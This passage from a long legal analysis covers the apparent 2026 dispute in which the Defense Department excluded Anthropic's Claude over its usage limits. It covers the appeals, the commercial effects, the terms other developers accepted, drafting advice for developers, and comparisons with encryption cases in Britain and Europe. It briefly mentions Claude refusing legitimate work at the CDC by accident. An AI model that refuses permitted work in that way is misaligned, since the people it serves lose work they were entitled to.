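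The Department moved away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, and that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. MeriTalk gave the deadline for removing Anthropic's software as September 29, four days after the D.C. Circuit ruled.

Michael had an incentive to describe the change as painless. If he was right, the case for an emergency designation is weaker, because the Department could apparently have replaced Claude through ordinary purchasing. But the move took months, which fits the Department's worry that Claude would become harder to remove the longer contractors built on it. Anthropic would not automatically regain the business if it won later.

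### The appeals

The government's appeal in the Ninth Circuit challenges the March preliminary injunction, which the August judgment replaced. The appeal may now serve little purpose, because courts usually treat an appeal from a preliminary injunction as moot once a permanent one replaces it. The appeal is paused and was still open in October. The government has 21 days after the Washington case is resolved to propose a next step.

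To overturn the August judgment, the government had to file a new appeal, and the usual 60-day limit ran out on October 26. The Clearinghouse's summary of the California case, revised a week before that date, mentions no new appeal, although NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* had reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling. If the government missed the deadline without getting an extension, Lin's judgment would be very hard to reopen, whatever happens in Washington.

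On October 13, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the full court would take the case. The designation applies in the meantime, and a decision to rehear the case would not suspend it unless the judges also granted a stay.

Morse relied on the court's record of reversing panels that had sided with the executive. In August 2020, the full court revived a lawsuit by the House of Representatives to make Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, testify. The same month, it refused to order a trial judge to drop the prosecution of Michael Flynn, as a panel had done. The court's membership also helps Anthropic, since Democratic presidents appointed seven of its eleven active judges. Judges don't always vote along those lines, though, and Judge Henderson, a Republican appointee, dissented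 in Anthropic's favour.

According to Bot Mutiny, the petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. That argument is more pressing because Congress allowed only one circuit to review section 4713 exclusions. Appeals courts can often leave a doubtful reading in place and see whether other circuits disagree, but here no other circuit will hear the question. The panel's reading will govern every such case unless the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes it.

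However, rehearing by a full court is "not favored" under the federal rules, and the D.C. Circuit grants very few requests. The petition cites the conflict with Lin's decision, but under the rules, the relevant conflicts are with the court's own precedents, the Supreme Court or another appeals court. A trial judge's ruling does not count, and Lin was applying a different statute. Judges who dislike the panel's opinion might also wait for a case with less contested facts, or they might expect the Supreme Court to be sympathetic to the Department and prefer not to invite its review.

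Morse's forecast is reasonable because this case has a dissent, an awkward recent precedent in *Hesai* and consequences for every technology supplier to the government. Rehearings are rare, which is a good reason for doubt, but the overall rate reflects mostly routine cases. If the full court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic will normally have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to hear it.

### What it cost Anthropic

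Anthropic feared losing defence-related revenue, and it also told Lin that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if the blocked measures returned and that more than a hundred customers had contacted it with concerns. According to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government did not rebut the revenue estimate but answered that the company's valuation had risen. Lin thought the rise showed only that her preliminary injunction was working.

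Anthropic grew quickly during the litigation. Fortune, citing a securities filing, reported that the company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Even the full value of the Department's 2025 agreement was little more than one percent of that quarter's revenue.

These figures do not refute the estimate, because Lin had blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott for most of the period, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have earned without the dispute. The count of worried customers is better evidence of alarm than of lost sales, since a customer who inquires may not cancel. But the section 4713 designation applied throughout, and the company kept growing. The boycott, which threatened its relations with thousands of private firms, was probably the more serious commercial danger.

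A smaller developer might not survive even the narrower exclusion. A company that earns most of its revenue from military software would lose its main customer at once, and other buyers would have little reason to wait for the appeal.

That prospect worried other suppliers. TechNet filed a brief with three other trade groups, including the Software & Information Industry Association. ACT, which represents app developers, filed separately. These groups have commercial reasons to want weaker exclusion powers, and some of their members have a stake in Anthropic. Support from employees of OpenAI and Google is more surprising, since their companies stood to take over the Department's business. They offered a brief in California on the day Anthropic sued and later filed one in the D.C. Circuit. They signed in their personal capacities, so the briefs show concern among people who build rival models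 but do not commit their employers.

### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within about a day of Anthropic's deadline. It accepted use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using them to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would keep running its own safety software, supply the models only through the cloud, and involve staff with security clearances. After criticism, it announced stronger wording on surveillance.

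xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" term for classified systems before Hegseth's ultimatum expired. Google reportedly agreed in the spring to any lawful government purpose. Its reported terms discourage mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but give Google no right to veto lawful operations. Outsiders cannot check most of these terms because the companies have not published the full contracts.

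OpenAI's arrangement suggests that the Department may tolerate limits if they largely restate existing law and leave operational decisions to the military. Such limits would not have satisfied Amodei on surveillance, because he thought existing law had not caught up with AI. For the Department, the difference is that it does not have to ask a company's permission for a lawful operation.

Under a literal reading of the D.C. Circuit majority's definition, however, "manipulate" describes OpenAI's controls better than Anthropic's contract terms. OpenAI operates safety software that can block a request, while Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two bans. The Department has not designated OpenAI, presumably because it finds those controls acceptable, and a supplier in that position depends on the Department not changing its mind.

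### What a developer's lawyer can now advise

A lawyer in California cannot simply rely on Lin's reasoning, because an agency that wants to exclude a supplier can use section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit will then apply Katsas's opinion wherever the supplier is based. Lin's reasoning is more useful against a government-wide ban, a boycott or a designation under section 3252.

Under Lin's approach, a company benefits from being open about the limits it wants in a contract, because a company that announces a restriction is hard to portray as a saboteur. Openness is no defence under the majority's approach, so a lawyer drafting the contract should try to reduce the Department's uncertainty instead. The contract could define a term like "lethal autonomous warfare" and settle any exceptions before deployment, so that no officer has to call the company during an operation. It could also let the Department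 keep using a tested version, require the developer to disclose changes in new ones, and set a handover period if the two sides fall out.

With these terms, the developer would still fall within the majority's definition. But it would have a specific answer when the Department says that no less intrusive measure is available. Anthropic's general offer to help with a transition did not provide one.

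Training a limit into the model is riskier, because Katsas described that conduct most directly. A cautious developer would sell the government a separate version containing only refusals the customer has accepted in writing, and would test that version on the customer's real tasks. Testing would catch accidental refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin and Henderson would not require a separate version if the developer disclosed its limits, but hiding a limit would be unwise under any of the opinions.

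A developer that follows this advice and moves its safety limits out of the model and into the contract may reduce its legal risk, but on a classified network it might never learn that the customer had broken them.

The September ruling could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the Department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Keeping quiet may preserve the relationship, but a developer that says nothing to anyone has no speech to base a retaliation claim on. A lawyer might suggest refusing the term in a short letter about the model's technical limits and publishing any wider views separately, preferably before negotiations begin. That would make it easier to tell whether the Department was responding to the refusal or to the speech.

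The developer should also ask officials for their reasons in writing. A written complaint about the press helped Anthropic before Lin but did not persuade Katsas, so a developer that sells mainly to the Department should not count on a court to protect it. Anthropic had enough money to litigate on both coasts and won its first injunction 17 days after it sued, but the Department could still exclude Claude under the other designation.

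## How do courts outside the United States review such demands?

Developers that sell their models abroad also deal with foreign governments, which answer to different courts. No European court seems to have ruled on a demand to loosen an AI model's safety restrictions. The closest cases are about encryption, another protection that companies build into their products and that officials sometimes want them to weaken.

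### A secret order to Apple

Apple offers an optional iCloud setting called Advanced Data Protection, which keeps the keys to customers' backups and photos on their own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if the police have a warrant. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the British Home Secretary had ordered Apple to make such data accessible, including that of users in other countries. Apple withdrew the setting from British customers that month and challenged the order.

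The order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice obliges a telecommunications operator to develop and maintain the ability to help when officials have a warrant, which can include the ability to remove encryption the operator has applied. The notice does not itself authorize surveillance, as Keenan and Basri explain in *The Ticker Tape* (2026). A Judicial Commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must first approve the notice. The company can ask the Home Secretary to review it and can then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a specialist court for surveillance cases. The company may not reveal that it has received a notice unless the Home Secretary gives permission.

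The Trump administration objected to the order, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop it. But the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office issued a new order in September. The new order covered only British users, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026). The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of "a change of circumstances", and Apple brought a second one in July 2026. American political pressure therefore seems to have narrowed the demand before any judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

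The British government's defence of the notice resembles the Department's complaint about a corporate "veto". *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that decisions about public safety must be made by elected governments and independent judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies". The spokesperson also compared access to an account with a search of a criminal's home, which a judge can authorize. The argument is serious because a setting that only the user can unlock puts some evidence beyond the reach of any warrant. But a search warrant affects one home, while a change to iCloud's encryption could expose every customer who relied on it.

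### What the tribunal decided about secrecy

The UK government at first tried to keep even the existence of Apple's case secret by asking for a hearing that would not appear in the public list of cases. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Investigatory Powers Tribunal called this "a truly extraordinary step" and refused. It also published the names of the parties and the subject of the case.

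The government then argued that confirming whether Apple had received a notice would damage national security. On November 19, 2026, the tribunal rejected that argument too and confirmed the notice. *UK can't keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges inferred that ministers, senior officials or their advisers had authorized briefings to newspapers. The government had also let Apple brief senior US officials. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew about the notice.

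British courts defer heavily on national security. In its 2025 judgment, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal said it had to accept the Home Secretary's assessment unless it was irrational or contained some other legal error. By 2026 the judges were putting more weight on how officials had prepared the assessment, relying on an earlier case in which MI5 had given false evidence to a court. Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) pointed out that the Home Secretary's evidence included no details of the leak investigations that she said had found no government source, and no assessment showing that the 2025 disclosures had done any harm.

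Judge Lin similarly compared the danger stated in Michael's memorandum with what officials had done. But the British ruling concerned only secrecy, which judges have long experience reviewing. Judges may be more cautious about second-guessing the Home Secretary on whether investigators need access to encrypted backups.

The contents of the notice are secret for now. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027, and Stanciuc reported that the tribunal can decide two of Apple's five grounds entirely in public. One concerns interception outside the United Kingdom, and the other is whether the government can use these notices to regulate the security a company offers its customers. Apple also argues that the notice interferes with human rights more than its aim requires, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

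Apple may find parts of its case harder to fight than Anthropic did, because it could lose on evidence it never sees. Anthropic could read the government's entire record in California, but the September hearing in London included a session that excluded Apple and two campaign groups with their own claim, Privacy International and Liberty. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) explained that a lawyer appointed to assist it argued in support of the excluded parties' interests.

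The Act's broad definition of telecommunications operators might cover a company that carries or stores users' conversations with a chatbot. A notice could then require the company to keep those conversations readable for investigators with a warrant. It is much harder to see how a notice could make a developer remove a ban on autonomous weapons, because these notices exist to support surveillance warrants.

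### A Telegram user against Russia

Apple's human rights argument rests partly on the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe. The Council is separate from the European Union and includes Britain. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian law that required messaging services to store users' communications and give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt them.

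In 2017 Russia's Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to help it decrypt the messages of several users suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for its end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening protection for everyone. A Russian court fined the company, and another ordered the app blocked. Anton Podchasov and other Telegram users challenged the decryption order, but the Russian courts held that it did not affect their rights.

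The human rights court let Podchasov sue because the law applied to every user of the service, whereas the plaintiffs in *Murthy* and *Clapper* lacked standing. If a developer quietly gave in to a government, its customers might therefore have a better chance of bringing a case in Europe than in the United States, at least if the government had acted under a general surveillance law.

The court unanimously found a violation of Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life and correspondence. It accepted that Russia had legitimate aims, including protecting national security and preventing crime. But it held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing a service to weaken encryption for all its users. It also pointed to calls for investigative methods that leave encryption intact. The court concluded that the law "cannot be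 regarded as necessary in a democratic society", in the passage reproduced by flyingpenguin's *European Court of Human Rights*.

The judgment has had little effect in Russia, which left the Convention in 2022, but IRIS Merlin noted that it is highly relevant to the remaining members. British courts must take it into account, although they do not have to follow it in every case.

The British government can argue that the Russian law was different, because it also required services to store everyone's messages and gave the security services direct access without adequate safeguards. Britain says its officials never have direct access to a company's systems and need a warrant to obtain data. Apple's best answer is that the court criticized the decryption duty separately, for a reason that applies no matter who holds the warrant. Limiting the notice to British users makes it less intrusive, but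 all of those users would still lose the protection.

### Proportionality, step by step

Proportionality is a test of whether the government has interfered with a right more than it needed to. The UK Supreme Court set out the usual British version in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013). The Treasury had ordered Britain's financial firms to stop doing business with an Iranian bank, saying that the bank's services had helped Iran's nuclear programme.

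A court first asks whether the government's aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, and then whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim. Next it asks whether a less intrusive measure could have achieved the aim without an unacceptable loss of effectiveness. Finally, it weighs the harm to the people affected against the likely benefit.

The Treasury lost by five votes to four because it had not justified singling out one bank when other Iranian banks posed a similar risk. Anthropic could make much the same argument about the risk of hidden functions. The court also held, by six votes to three, that the Treasury should have given the bank a chance to respond before acting against it.

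The table shows how these questions would apply to the notice and to Anthropic's exclusion. No court has yet answered them in either case.

| Question | Apple's notice | Excluding Anthropic from military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aim important enough? | Yes, investigating terrorism and serious crime | Yes, keeping military systems reliable |
| Does the measure serve the aim? | Yes, if suspects use encrypted backups | Probably, if Anthropic might build unwanted limits into Claude |
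| Would a milder measure work? | Officials could search or hack suspects' devices, though this might fail more often | The Department could buy elsewhere or test new versions before using them |
| Is the harm worth the benefit? | Weaker security for many innocent users, against more evidence in some cases | Lost business and a deterrent to other suppliers, against less uncertainty in operations |

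Section 4713 also requires the Department to consider less intrusive measures, but the D.C. Circuit majority largely deferred to its judgment on them. A court applying proportionality must decide for itself whether the government has struck a fair balance. A developer can therefore challenge even a decision that a reasonable official could have made.

The difference is smaller in practice when the government's case depends on a prediction about security. In *Lord Carlile* (2014), the UK Supreme Court reviewed the Home Secretary's refusal to admit Maryam Rajavi, an Iranian opposition leader whom members of Parliament had invited to speak. The Home Secretary feared that Iran would retaliate against British interests. The court applied the proportionality test, but four of the five judges accepted this prediction and upheld the ban. A British court might be just as reluctant to reject an official's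 prediction that a developer would interfere with military software.

### Challenging the European Commission

The European Union's AI Act mostly pushes developers to add safeguards. It does not cover AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a customer also uses such a system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use. A developer that sells one general-purpose model to both armies and businesses therefore still has duties under the Act for its commercial product.

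Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the developer to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises serious and well-supported concerns about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

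Suppose the Commission finds that a model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks and tells the developer to withdraw the model until it refuses such requests. The developer would normally have at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acted. In an urgent case, the Commission could act first and hear the developer promptly afterwards, much as an agency can under section 4713.

The developer could then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, usually within two months of receiving it. Under the Act, the Commission "requests" such a measure, but it can fine a developer for refusing, so the developer would have a strong argument that the request is legally binding and open to challenge. The developer could argue that the Commission lacked the power, ignored a required procedure, broke a rule of EU law or misused its powers. Misuse of powers means using a power mainly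 for a purpose other than the one the law allows, which is close to pretext.

Suing does not suspend the decision. To get a separate order suspending it, the developer must show a plausible case and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm, and judges rarely treat lost money as irreparable. On technical questions, the court gives the Commission room for judgment but checks whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. The court has more power over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase. Either side can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

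The developer could also rely on the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. This is an advantage over US law, because the developer would not have to prove that its model's design is speech. In *Scarlet Extended* (2011), the Court of Justice rejected an order that would have made a Belgian internet provider filter all its customers' traffic for pirated files, indefinitely and at its own expense. The court found that the order would have seriously infringed the provider's freedom to run its business.

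But this freedom often gives way to other interests. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), the court upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights let rivals show short extracts for little or no payment. A requirement that a model refuse to help with cyberattacks would probably survive if the Commission had good evidence of the danger. An order to monitor every user's conversations indefinitely would look more like the Belgian filter.

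### Could Anthropic's dispute happen in Europe?

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argued that the dispute "could not take the same shape" in Europe. A laboratory that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, and there would be "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to".

The AI Act gives a developer no help against a defence ministry that wants fewer limits on a military system. But Anthropic's two bans were also contract terms, and the Department punished the company under procurement laws. European governments have similar laws. The EU's 2009 directive on defence procurement lets an authority exclude a supplier found "not to possess the reliability necessary to exclude risks" to national security, and the authority may rely on secret sources. In Britain, the Procurement Act 2023 lets a minister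 put a supplier on a debarment list if it threatens national security. The supplier can appeal to a court if the minister has made a material mistake of law.

If the French defence ministry asked Mistral, a French AI company, to accept "all lawful uses" and excluded it as unreliable when it refused, Mistral could challenge the exclusion in the French courts under the rules that implement the directive. It could argue that openly refusing a term doesn't make a supplier unreliable, that the ministry had punished it for its public statements, and that a milder measure would have been enough. The ministry would reply that it cannot rely on a supplier that reserves the right to refuse lawful missions. The judges would face much the same disagreement that divided Katsas and Henderson.

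A European case would still differ in several ways. An exclusion under the directive applies to a particular contract, so it would not by itself produce a government-wide ban or a boycott by private firms. The EU courts also could not simply take over the case, because national security remains each member state's responsibility. France might claim that the contract fell outside the directive, since the EU treaties let states protect their essential security interests in the arms trade. The Court of Justice reads that exception narrowly and requires the state to prove that it needs the exception.
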